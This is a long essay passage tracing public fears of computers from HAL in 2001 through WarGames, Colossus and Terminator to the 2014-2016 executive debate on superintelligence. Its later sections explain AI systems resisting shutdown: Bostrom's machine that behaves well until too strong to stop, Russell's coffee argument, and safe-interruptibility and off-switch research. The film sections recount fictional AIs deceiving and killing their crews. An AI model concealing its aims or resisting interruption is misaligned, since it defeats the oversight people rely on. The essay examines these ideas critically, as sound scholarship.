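IBM's help began as part of a commercial arrangement. According to Mental Floss' *Stanley Kubrick's Letters*, Kubrick told an MGM executive on 14 May 1965 that he had hired Roger Caras to win the cooperation of large companies and exploit "cross plugging". Companies would help with the film, and both sides would get publicity.

The ship's computer was then called Athena and was going to have a woman's voice. The firm of Eliot Noyes, an industrial designer who worked for IBM, drew up plans for it and called the project "IBM Movie". The Computer History Museum's *Description of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer design* (1965) is dated 20 July 1965 and already lists Bowman and Poole among the crew. A companion drawing, *Design drawing of "Athena" (later HAL 9000) computer* (1965), shows a command post inside the machine. The finished film also has a room inside HAL,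 where Bowman disconnects it. The idea may not have come from IBM's designers, though, because they were working from Clarke's story.

*The making of '2001* (Kenigsberg, 2020) describes a letter in which Kubrick called IBM's drawings for a computer "useless". In August 1965 Frederick Ordway, one of his scientific advisers, passed on a request for something simpler, a computer room with equipment the actors could use in action scenes. On 22 September Kubrick asked Caras to find "a mad computer expert", ideally someone from IBM in England, to advise on dialogue and jargon.

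Abrams thinks that phrase echoes Dr Strangelove, the ex-Nazi scientist in Kubrick's previous film. The rest of the memo, which the British Film Institute reprints in *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*, suggests Kubrick meant something milder, someone who thought about the future of computers and wasn't a "stick-in-the-mud".

By the summer of 1966 Kubrick had finished filming the actors. On 31 August he asked Caras whether IBM knew "that one of the main themes of the story is a psychotic computer", because he didn't want to get anyone into trouble or leave IBM feeling swindled. Caras replied on 13 September that he had explained the change in the script to IBM at length some time earlier. That suggests IBM had joined the project when the computer had a more innocent part. To be certain, Caras had now also telephoned C. C. Hollister, IBM's corporate director of public relations,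 and told him that HAL causes human deaths.

IBM didn't object to the story, but it set conditions. It would accept a screen credit if the other companies got one, as long as the film didn't connect IBM's name with the equipment failure. CinemaBlend's *Letter Reveals Why Kubrick Worried About Offending IBM* quotes a further condition, that the credit must not list IBM as technical adviser for the computer.

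So about a year and a half before the premiere, IBM's head of public relations apparently knew that a computer would murder most of the crew, and tried only to keep IBM's name away from the murders. IBM's campaign in the 1950s had a much broader aim. But the account of the telephone call comes from Caras, whose job was to keep companies on good terms with the production. IBM's own record of the call, if one exists, would be better evidence of what Hollister thought.

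### The logos and the name

In a more dramatic story, IBM demanded that Kubrick remove its logos from *Discovery*'s instrument panels and advised employees not to see the film. Abrams repeats this, but his source is David Hughes's 2000 book *The Complete Kubrick*, not the archive he uses to document the letters about Caras and Hollister. The story also fits badly with the film. Slate's *Is HAL Really IBM?* (2013) points out an IBM logo on the space suit of Bowman, who disconnects HAL. That logo would have been an obvious one to remove if IBM had wanted to disappear from the film.

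A limited version of the logo story could still be true, in which IBM asked for its name to be removed from equipment that HAL controlled. That would match the terms Caras reported. The claim about a warning to employees needs separate evidence, such as an internal memo.

Each letter of HAL comes just before the matching letter of IBM in the alphabet, and many people have taken the name for a hidden attack on the company. According to Woot, the mathematics writer Martin Gardner popularized the theory, and Clarke wrote to *Scientific American* the following month to deny it. Clarke insisted that HAL came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic", which describe ways of solving problems. Kubrick said it would have taken a cryptographer to spot the coincidence, and Clarke said the two of them would have changed the name if they had noticed it.

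Abrams suspects Kubrick of misdirection and cites a calculation that puts the odds against a coincidence at 8,788 to 1. The figure can be reconstructed from the 26³, or 17,576, possible strings of three letters. Two of them, HAL and JCN, are made by moving every letter of IBM one place in the same direction through the alphabet. But this assumes the three letters were chosen at random, whereas Kubrick and Clarke needed a name an actor could say to a colleague. If they were choosing from 100 short first names, a number invented for illustration, the chance of hitting on Hal by accident would be 1 in 100.

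A coincidence this unlikely is evidence for the joke, but how sure anyone should be also depends on how likely the joke seemed beforehand. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Clarke and Kubrick would hide IBM's name like this should now put it at about 50%, and someone who started at 10% should be over 90% sure. Both men's denials count against the joke. So does Kubrick's letter of August 1966, because a man who had planted an insult would be taking a risk by drawing attention to the film's treatment of IBM, though a suspicious reader could say that he was worried because he had planted it. Abrams concedes that nobody will ever know for certain.

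Abrams also argues that HAL alludes to the IBM punch-card machines that the Nazis used to persecute the Jews. He presents this as a reading of the film, and he quotes no letters between Kubrick and Caras that mention the subject.

HAL's last scene has a better documented link to IBM. Clarke had seen an IBM 704 sing "Daisy Bell" in an early demonstration of computer speech, and according to Slate he decided to have HAL sing the same song. The choice seems more like a tribute than an accusation. Abrams writes that the public has linked HAL with IBM ever since, which is plausible, though he cites no survey.

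### Advice from Minsky and Good

Kubrick wanted the technology in the film to be believable and consulted more than 30 technical experts, including Marvin Minsky of MIT. The Museum of the Moving Image's *Graphic Films and the Inception of 2001* names Minsky among the people whose advice Kubrick sought, and according to Afflictor, a 1966 *New Yorker* profile of Kubrick mentioned him as a technical consultant. In an interview for the book *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky recalled seeing a set on which the modules of HAL's brain had coloured labels. He told Kubrick that a real computer would consist of plain black boxes, because it wouldn't need labels to know what was in them. Kubrick had the set changed, but he wouldn't tell Minsky what HAL was going to do.

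The other adviser, I. J. Good, argued in a 1965 article that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people could, and that those would design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made this point, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

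Both men appear in Clarke's novel, where they show in the 1980s how networks of artificial neurons can grow by themselves according to a learning program, much as a brain develops. In the novel, nobody ever knows exactly how a particular machine such as HAL works inside, and it would be far too complicated to understand anyway. The IBM salesmen had assumed in their argument that a programmer wrote every instruction, but Clarke imagined a computer that nobody had programmed in that sense, an idea he borrowed from people who worked in the field.

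The film's timing also came from the field. HAL says that it became operational in January 1992, and Minsky's thirty-year forecast in *Fortune* had pointed to 1994.

The fear in *2001* therefore came partly from within computer research. Good had published his worry about control three years before the premiere and had found it in science fiction, and Clarke then put Good into a novel. Treating *2001* and Good's article as two independent warnings partly counts the same opinion twice. Scientists who later noticed that HAL resembled their own ideas may have been recognising ideas that came from their own field.

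Still, the film's two writers, not its advisers, were responsible for HAL's breakdown and the murders. Minsky helped with the look of a thinking machine without knowing the plot. An article on the making of the film, from the American Society of Cinematographers, praised its technical accuracy "with the possible exception of an 'uptight' computer".

### What surveys found after 1968

The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram saw *2001* as a child in 1968, a year before he saw a real computer. In *Learning about the Future from 2001* (2018), he recalls being excited by its world of bright screens with computers running everything, a picture he carried around for years. He was looking back after fifty years, and he is hardly a typical viewer, since he went on to found a software company. But his case is a reminder that a film that puts some people off computers can attract others to them.

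In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented the computing profession, polled American adults together with *Time* magazine. 54% agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, and 40% disagreed. About nine in ten said a person could not escape the influence of computers. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short notice apparently about this poll, reports that most Americans thought computers were improving life.

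A Canadian study of the same year examined in more detail what people thought a computer was. The government's Department of Communications wanted to know whether Canadians would welcome computer services at home. Its contractor held group discussions in Toronto and Montreal, then surveyed 1,030 people across the country in June 1971. The results are in the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972).

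Of the Canadians, 53% felt there was almost no limit to what computers could do, and 35% thought that computers could make some important decisions better than people. But most people who were impressed by what computers could do evidently didn't think of them as minds. Only 16% of those asked saw the computer as an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of that group (under 8% of everyone asked) thought it more intelligent than the average person. Fourteen per cent said that computers could think the way humans do.

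More of them worried about everyday things. Sixty-two per cent agreed that computers make people feel they are just becoming numbers, 55% that computers would make people think less, and 37% that computers threatened personal privacy. On the question closest to the fear of machines in charge, 28% felt that computers would take over their personal lives. Some of them may have been thinking of bills and records rather than a machine like HAL, since half of the respondents had noticed computerised bills at home and only 13% said they had ever had direct contact with a computer.

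The researchers also grouped answers that tended to go together. They named the largest cluster "Depersonalization/Loss of Control", and it accounted for 17.4% of the variation in people's answers. Loss of control here meant something more ordinary than being unable to switch off a hostile machine. The people who scored highest were outside the main workforce, worried about leaks of personal information and expected computers to change their children's lives greatly. Seeing the computer as a "supermachine" was a separate cluster, which accounted for 4.5%. The size of a cluster depends partly on how many questions touch on it, so the first fear wasn't necessarily four times as strong as the second. But because the two clusters were separate, someone could feel reduced to a number without thinking that computers were especially clever.

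The third survey came from *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports the answers of 843 people in the United States and Germany, collected between February and July 1975. The respondents were mostly optimistic. About 85% agreed that computers would improve education, and 73% of the adults agreed that a computer was a tool like a hammer or a lathe. Only 37% of the adults said that computers dehumanize society, compared with 54% in the AFIPS poll four years earlier, which Ahl interpreted as a positive shift in attitude.

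Ahl's survey is a doubtful source. About a third of the respondents had training or experience in using computers, probably a far larger share than in the general public at the time. Ahl writes that 36% of the respondents were young people or students, but the full table in Creative Computing lists 300 adults and 543 young people, which makes the young 64%. He seems to have swapped the two groups. None of the 17 statements was about whether computers can think or might get out of control, so the survey measured attitudes to computers but not the fear that HAL represents.

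The question about numbers also shows how much such figures depend on who is asked and how. In 1971, 54% of Americans said that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number, while 62% of Canadians said that computers make you feel people are just becoming numbers. The film came out in both countries in 1968, so it can't explain this eight-point gap, which may come from the wording, the country or the sample. A fall of 17 points between two surveys with different samples may have a similar cause. If the fall was real and the film caused it, then the film made people calmer about computers.

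Lee's American survey of 1963 is the only measurement here from before the film, and the Canadian study comes closest to repeating it. Two of the Canadian statements, that computers can think the way humans can and that there is almost no limit to what they can do, are nearly the same as Lee's. But any difference between the Americans of 1963 and the Canadians of 1971 might be national, or might reflect eight years in which far more people received computerised bills and watched computers help to land astronauts on the Moon. The Canadian researchers described their results as "frozen in time" and warned readers not to use them to identify trends.

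Even an exact repeat of Lee's survey might have missed an effect, because most people hadn't seen *2001*. The early takings Abrams gives total roughly $9 million. At an assumed $1.50 a ticket, that would be about six million tickets, in a country of some 200 million people. If one American in ten had seen the film by 1971, and it had made those viewers 20 percentage points more likely to call computers frightening, a very large effect for one film, the national figure would have risen by two points. Two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by four points by chance.

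## 1970 to 2013: WarGames, The Terminator and products compared with HAL

The computers in three American films made between 1970 and 1984 control nuclear missiles, so their faults threaten everyone, whereas HAL could kill only the people on its own ship. Something different goes wrong in each of the three films, and an engineer would need a different remedy for each, though people who argue about AI often treat them as one story in which a machine turns on its makers.

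### Three defence computers

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives control of its missiles to a computer inside a mountain. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it in with its own power supply so that neither an enemy nor a panicking official can interfere. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until people restore it. They then merge and take charge of the world, explaining that people built Colossus to prevent war and that it is now doing so.

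Colossus never malfunctions. Its makers gave it the goal of peace but did not rule out dictatorship as a way to reach it. They also deliberately left out an off switch, because an enemy might have used it. IBM's salesmen had told customers that a computer does only what it is told, and this is more or less true of Colossus. The film is the least famous of the three, but it comes closest to Good's worry about keeping a very capable machine under control.

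In *WarGames* (1983), a drill reveals that many missile officers won't turn their launch keys, so the military gives the job to WOPR, a computer that simulates nuclear wars. David Lightman, a teenager hunting for new video games, connects to it by telephone through a back door its programmer left and picks a game called "Global Thermonuclear War". History of Information's *"WarGames", an Early Science Fiction Film Focusing on Hacking* describes the computer as unable to tell simulation from reality. WOPR keeps playing after David hangs up and tries to work out the real launch codes. David and the programmer get it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

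The danger in WarGames comes from an open phone line, a program that can't tell a game from a war, and the decision to take people out of the silos. WOPR isn't hostile to anyone. Closing the phone line would have kept David out, but putting the officers back in the silos might not have been enough, because the generals also mistake the simulated attack on their screens for a real one and nearly retaliate.

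*The Terminator* (1984) gives its computer much less attention. A soldier from the future explains in a few sentences that a defence network called Skynet became intelligent, decided that all people, not just the enemy, were a threat, and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. The rest is mostly a chase, and the film never explains why Skynet reached that decision. The 1991 sequel supplies a reason close to HAL's. Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to switch it off, and it fights back. Most people mainly remember the robot with a human face, which is only a weapon that Skynet uses, and that image later became an obstacle for campaigners on AI risk. Nobody hacks Skynet or Colossus, so a better password would not have prevented either crisis, as it would have in *WarGames*.

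### Reagan watches WarGames

*WarGames* also has the best-documented effect on policy of any film about computers. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw. Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He tells the story in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*. Mark Weinberg, a White House press officer who was in the room, recalls that Mrs Reagan was the first to ask whether such a thing could really happen.

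The following Wednesday, 8 June, Reagan met cabinet members, generals and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, the president put down his index cards and recounted the film's plot while some legislators suppressed smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether someone could break into its most sensitive computers. Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A week later Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question led to a series of memos and meetings and, fifteen months later, to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

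An official list and an eyewitness confirm the screening, but the evidence that Reagan's question led to the directive is weaker. On 7 September 1983 a CIA official sent the agency's deputy director a note with an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, the draft came from a working group that a National Security Council staff member had set up to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 82 days after Reagan's question, to look at a text that the NSA had prepared. The note doesn't mention the film or the president's question.

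One detail in it does fit Kaplan's account. The official pointed out that the new draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, which significantly changed its scope. Reagan's question might explain the addition, but so might the spread of computers connected to phone lines, the reason given in the final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The lack of any mention of the film is only weak evidence against Kaplan, because the official was warning his superior about a dispute over the NSA's role and may not have known what had prompted the project. A memo from the council's staff in June or July 1983 would be stronger evidence.

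Congress was also taking an interest in computer security. In testimony on the directive, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, cited a House subcommittee's April 1984 report on the subject. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. *WarGames* may have influenced Congress too. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* claims that the film directly influenced Reagan's thinking on hackers, and his question to Vessey supports that. The film probably hurried or widened a revision that officials would have had to make eventually.

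The directive is harder to connect with fear of thinking machines. The threats named in NSDD-145 are foreign governments, terrorists and criminals who intercept messages or get into computers without permission. The directive made the secretary of defence responsible for protecting these systems, with the director of the NSA as "national manager". Its definition of an automated information system includes word processors. An undated White House draft also dealt with foreigners buying property that might threaten the security of American communications.

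NSDD-145 therefore dealt with the open phone line in *WarGames*, but it contains no rule about the other two faults shown in the film, programs that confuse a simulation with an attack and the removal of people from control of missile launches. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that more humans were put in the loop because Reagan saw the film. If that happened, it must have been through some other order. Weinberg denies that films shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, on which the president had made up his mind long before. Reagan probably had no settled opinion about computer security, so a film could more easily have influenced him there.

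The film's warning came from an expert. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the air force, gave a paper on the risks of letting many people share a computer over a network. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superior not to burden the project with security requirements. In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a boy could really telephone a military computer. Ware had helped design the software for the air defence command's computer. According to Kaplan, he told them that it was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a port open so that they could work from home at weekends.

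So Ware's warning reached the president through a film, about sixteen years after Ware first gave it. The social scientist David Kirby calls this "the WarGames effect", and told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise on films in the hope of frightening people into supporting their cause. The film showed Reagan a possibility he hadn't considered, as defenders of "fictional insight" say fiction can, and he asked someone who could check it. If he had ordered new security measures because of the plot alone, he would have made the mistake that Yudkowsky describes.

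The effect on national security policy soon faded. Civil libertarians in Congress didn't want a spy agency supervising domestic computers, and Congress passed a law that took that power away. Kaplan writes that senior officials in the 1990s had forgotten the directive, if they had ever known of it. MEL Magazine reports that the committee NSDD-145 called for was never formed. That is doubtful, because two years later the directive's Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986).

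The Reagan Library lists roughly 350 film screenings over Reagan's eight years in office. They include *Short Circuit* (1986), a comedy by the director of *WarGames* about a military robot that comes to life and is gentle, but not *The Terminator*. People remember the screening of 4 June 1983 because it had consequences, so it is good evidence that a film can affect policy but poor evidence of how often that happens. A similar story about Joe Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film followed forty years later.

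### What people worried about in 1983 and 1984

An Australian survey published in 1983, the year of *WarGames*, found people worried that computers would take jobs and dehumanise them, and uneasy about how much control computers could have over their lives. None of the three films' plots involves job losses. The unease about control sounds more like *Colossus*, but people can feel controlled by a computer that refuses them a loan or gets their electricity bill wrong without imagining that it wants anything.

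The survey's author suggested that attitudes might have changed since the American study that Lee published in 1970, but the comparison calls for caution. Lee did his interviews in 1963, so the gap was nearly twenty years, not the decade the author had in mind. The Canadians of 1971 had also voiced much the same worries about dehumanisation and control as the Australians. The apparent change may have come from asking different questions in a different country.

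*Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) reports on a telephone survey of 1,076 Texans conducted between February and May 1984, less than a year after *WarGames* came out. In the survey, 52% thought the government would be able to use the new technology to invade people's privacy. The film had shown a boy breaking into the government's computer, but these Texans, like the members of Congress who objected to NSDD-145, were worried about the government intruding on the public.

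The Texans weren't gloomy overall. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that everyone needed to know about computers, and 58% expected the technology to give them more control over what they watched and read. As in Lee's survey, their answers didn't fall on a single scale from optimism to pessimism. None of the five statements was about machines that think or disobey, so the survey can't show whether *WarGames* had made Texans more afraid of such machines.

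### How companies handled the comparison with HAL

By the late 1990s companies were selling products that could answer questions or talk, and journalists kept comparing them with HAL. Some companies made the comparison themselves. There seems to be no survey of whether the companies' responses calmed anybody, but we can still ask whether each response made sense.

Apple joked about HAL in a commercial during the Super Bowl in January 1999. HAL, shown as a red lens, speaks to Dave from the year 2001 and recalls how computers began to misbehave when the year 2000 arrived. He admits that only the Macintosh was designed to cope. Many programs of the time stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900, and companies were spending heavily on repairs. Apple's use of a famously dangerous film computer to sell its own suggests that it expected viewers to find HAL more funny than frightening.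 The commercial also presented the danger as a problem with other companies' machines. The date problem was a real case of computers causing trouble by doing what they were told, and HAL's explanation in the commercial is less sinister than the one in Clarke's novel.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin went beyond joking about HAL and treated it as a goal. In an interview in the early 2000s, he said that the ultimate search engine would be something like HAL, though he hoped it would never have the bug that made HAL kill the ship's occupants. The remark is funny, but it rests on the assumption that an engineer could remove HAL's tendency to kill without affecting its usefulness.

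Whether that is right depends on which explanation of HAL one accepts. In Clarke's version, HAL kills because its orders conflict and it is clever enough to find a way to carry them out. There is no faulty code to correct, and a more capable HAL with the same orders might have been more dangerous. A better defence for Brin would have been that a search engine that knows as much as HAL but controls no doors or air supply can't do what HAL did, whatever goes wrong inside it. That defence works only as long as the company keeps the search engine from controlling other systems.

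In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, brought a group of AI researchers to Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of their work. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened the meeting. Newspapers reported that summer that the researchers agreed they were a long way from building a machine like HAL, but thought it reasonable to worry about jobs and about machines that imitate people. Most doubted that machines would suddenly become superintelligent or that people would lose control of them on a large scale, but they wanted more research on how to keep complex systems from behaving unexpectedly.

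"A long way from HAL" was probably a fair summary in 2009, but it is a crude measure of progress. HAL plays chess, reads lips, holds a conversation, runs a ship and deceives its crew, and there was no reason to expect engineers to achieve all of these at once. Computers had been beating the best human chess players since the 1990s, for example. The phrase also means only that a machine like HAL is far off, which is no assurance that it will be safe once it is built.

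IBM had the most delicate problem, since many people already believed that HAL's name was a joke about the company. In February 2011 its question-answering computer, Watson, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM had named it after the Thomas Watson who put a calculator in the company's lobby in 1948, but to people who didn't know the company's history, the name suggested Sherlock Holmes's loyal assistant. On stage Watson appeared as a globe crossed by moving lines of light, with no face or single lens like HAL's. But its voice, like HAL's, was calm, male and polite.

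The most useful part of the redesign was probably a display of Watson's three most likely answers and its confidence in each. HAL sounds just as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. When Watson wrongly answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities, it added a row of question marks. Showing confidence this way helps people notice when a machine is guessing. It would help less with a machine that had a reason to hide what it was doing, as HAL did.

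IBM also offered a different fictional computer as the model for Watson. David Ferrucci, who led the project, said that people asked him whether Watson was HAL, but that he had in mind the computer on *Star Trek*, which people question aloud and which asks for more detail when it needs it. The comparison was fair as a description, because Watson answered questions and controlled nothing. But the *Star Trek* computer usually obeys because the writers needed it to, so it is no better evidence that such machines are safe than HAL is that they are dangerous.

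In 2018, IBM and the aircraft maker Airbus presented CIMON, an assistant for astronauts on the International Space Station. It was a floating white sphere about the size of a medicine ball, with a simple cartoon face on a screen. Its name recalled Simon Wright, a helpful flying brain in the *Captain Future* stories, so its makers too had a friendlier fictional model. CIMON could talk, film and show instructions, but it didn't run the station.

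The announcement came as *2001* turned fifty, and people thought of HAL despite CIMON's face. An article in The Conversation, *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)*, went almost at once from CIMON to superintelligent machines that might wipe out the human species, though it concluded that the main danger was a cyberwar started by people. When the German astronaut Alexander Gerst tried CIMON out that November, it kept talking about the music it had been playing, even after he told it to stop, and then asked him to be nice. Viewers of the video again compared it with HAL, though CIMON was a ball that Gerst could push away with one hand and posed no danger to him.

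## 2014 to 2022: Technology executives disagree about superintelligence

Before 2014, technology companies mostly answered questions about HAL with a joke or a reassurance. That year several of the best-known people in technology and science, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, began to say in public that people were right to fear superintelligent computers. The roboticist Kevin Warwick had made much the same prediction in 1997, as the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop points out. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published a long warning in *Wired* in 2000, but he and Warwick had smaller audiences than Hawking and Musk.

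### The warnings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Much of the book rests on two claims. The first is that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very intelligent machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. The second is that a machine will usually do better at almost any goal if it stays switched on, keeps the goal and gets more resources. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips might therefore take everything people need to live without being hostile towards them, a scenario much closer to *Colossus* than to *The Terminator*.

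On 2 August Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. Live Science's *Elon Musk* quotes him calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At a symposium at MIT on 24 October, he called AI probably the "biggest existential threat" to humanity, Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He also wanted some regulatory oversight, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*. When somebody asked whether this meant no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, Musk replied that HAL was "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind.

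Hawking told the BBC on 2 December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, said in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quotes Hawking, Gates and Musk, and reports that Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that sponsored research on the risks.

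That January the institute also published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a technology writer using the name malachiorion (2015), who had spoken to the institute, complained that reporters were misrepresenting the letter on purpose. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, and Yoshua Bengio both signed the institute's letter, and at about the same time both were telling journalists that the fear was exaggerated. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* noted that many of the Silicon Valley tycoons who warned about AI had put more money into it.

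### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reassurance. In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub shared under the same title on 27 February 2015, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to do anything productive about it now. He used the comparison again at the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. According to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he added that he didn't object to people starting committees to study the danger, but didn't want to be on one. Both times he thought job losses were the more urgent problem.

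LeCun made a similar argument in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (March 2015). He thought human-level AI was so difficult that superintelligence was not worth discussing for the foreseeable future.

Ng argues that the danger is far away and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. On the first point, the astronomer Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought that the two camps disagreed about how fast AI was advancing, not about where it was heading. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes a survey of the most cited living AI scientists that doesn't support a confident estimate of "hundreds of years". The scientists strongly expected machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person to arrive this century, but found it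 very hard to say when.

Uncertainty about the date is also a reason to start early. Suppose that there is a one in ten chance of a superintelligence within thirty years, and that learning to control one takes twenty. Anyone who wants to be ready by then has to start within ten years, even though the superintelligence will probably arrive later or not at all.

Hawking made this point with three other scientists, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. In *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent on 1 May 2014, they imagined a superior alien civilisation telling us it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would just reply that we'd leave the lights on. Russell also revised Ng's comparison in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he wrote that AI research was more like a plan to move the whole human race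 to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The two Mars comparisons differ on whether people would get a second chance. Ng compared dangerous AI to overpopulation, which builds up slowly enough that colonists could deal with it when it came. Russell compared it to a lack of air, which would kill them on the first day. How far off such an AI is doesn't settle which comparison is right.

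*Popular Science* also claimed that few people who worked in AI worried much about superintelligence. Krakovna (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, responded by pointing to the blogger Scott Alexander's list of prominent AI researchers. Alexander had looked for people with strong views about extreme risk or a near-term leap in AI, so his list could show that such researchers existed but not how common they were. A much later survey supports the magazine's claim. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers about their worries, and that the answers suggest most are not preoccupied with extinction. However, a researcher can think a disaster fairly likely and worry more about something else.

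### "Start turning off the computers"

Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave another answer in June 2016 at the Brilliant Minds conference in Stockholm. Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* quotes it at length. If computers became so intelligent that they wanted to destroy us because of some bug, he asked, wouldn't people notice and start turning them off? He then described a race in which people switched off one computer after another while the AI moved itself to new ones. "It's a movie", he concluded, and said that the current state of the earth didn't support any such scenario.

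Schmidt also pointed out that Hawking and Musk weren't computer scientists. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he added that Musk had put money into OpenAI, a research company that promoted the kind of AI they were discussing. But Russell, who made the same argument as Hawking in the same newspaper article, was a computer scientist. Musk's investment might mean he was less frightened than he sounded, but it would also make sense if he expected others to build the machine anyway.

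Schmidt was right about 2016, when no AI could have evaded its operators like that, but the worry was about much more capable machines. In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom asked where the off switch for the internet was, and why chimpanzees hadn't switched off humanity. He argued in his book that a machine that understood it could be shut down would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. In that case people wouldn't notice anything wrong. Even if they suspected something, they might hesitate, because switching off a system that runs a country's payments or electricity would be very expensive.

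Russell replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death the way HAL does in Clarke's novel.

In the month Schmidt spoke, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published a paper on this problem. They imagined a robot that earns rewards for sorting boxes in a warehouse and larger ones for bringing boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot may learn that going outside brings less reward, although its owner wants it to go out in dry weather. A robot could similarly learn to avoid the person who interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some common learning methods can keep interruptions from affecting what the robot learns, and that others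 need changing first.

Schmidt gave a better answer about two weeks after Stockholm. On 28 June, Schmidt and Thrun (2016) wrote in *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence* that no researcher wanted to be part of a "Hollywood science-fiction dystopia", but also that Google was studying how to make sure people could interrupt an AI system whenever they needed to. Google would have had little reason to study this if turning off the computers were as easy as Schmidt had suggested.

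The rest of their article is less convincing. They recalled that people once thought electricity too dangerous and that the fear subsided as millions came to use it. But electricity did kill people, and it became safer partly because engineers took the danger seriously, invented fuses and wrote wiring standards. They also praised self-driving cars because when one car makes a mistake, all of them can learn from it, which is an advantage only if somebody survives the mistake.

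Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out in 2016 when a robot would want to leave its off switch alone. Their robot has a plan whose value to its owner, U, it doesn't know for certain. If it goes ahead, it can expect the average value of U. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. It can also wait for the owner, who knows U, to approve a good plan or switch the robot off to stop a bad one:

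value of going ahead = E[U]

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse, because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0. In a made-up example, the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is then worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about its plan and on the owner being reliable enough. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and one whose owner makes mistakes may do better to go ahead. In the example, if the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. This falls below 2, the value of going ahead, once the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time. So whether people can switch a machine off depends partly on how they design it. The robot in this model also shares its owner's goals, which is the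 hardest part to build.

### "No drive to dominate"

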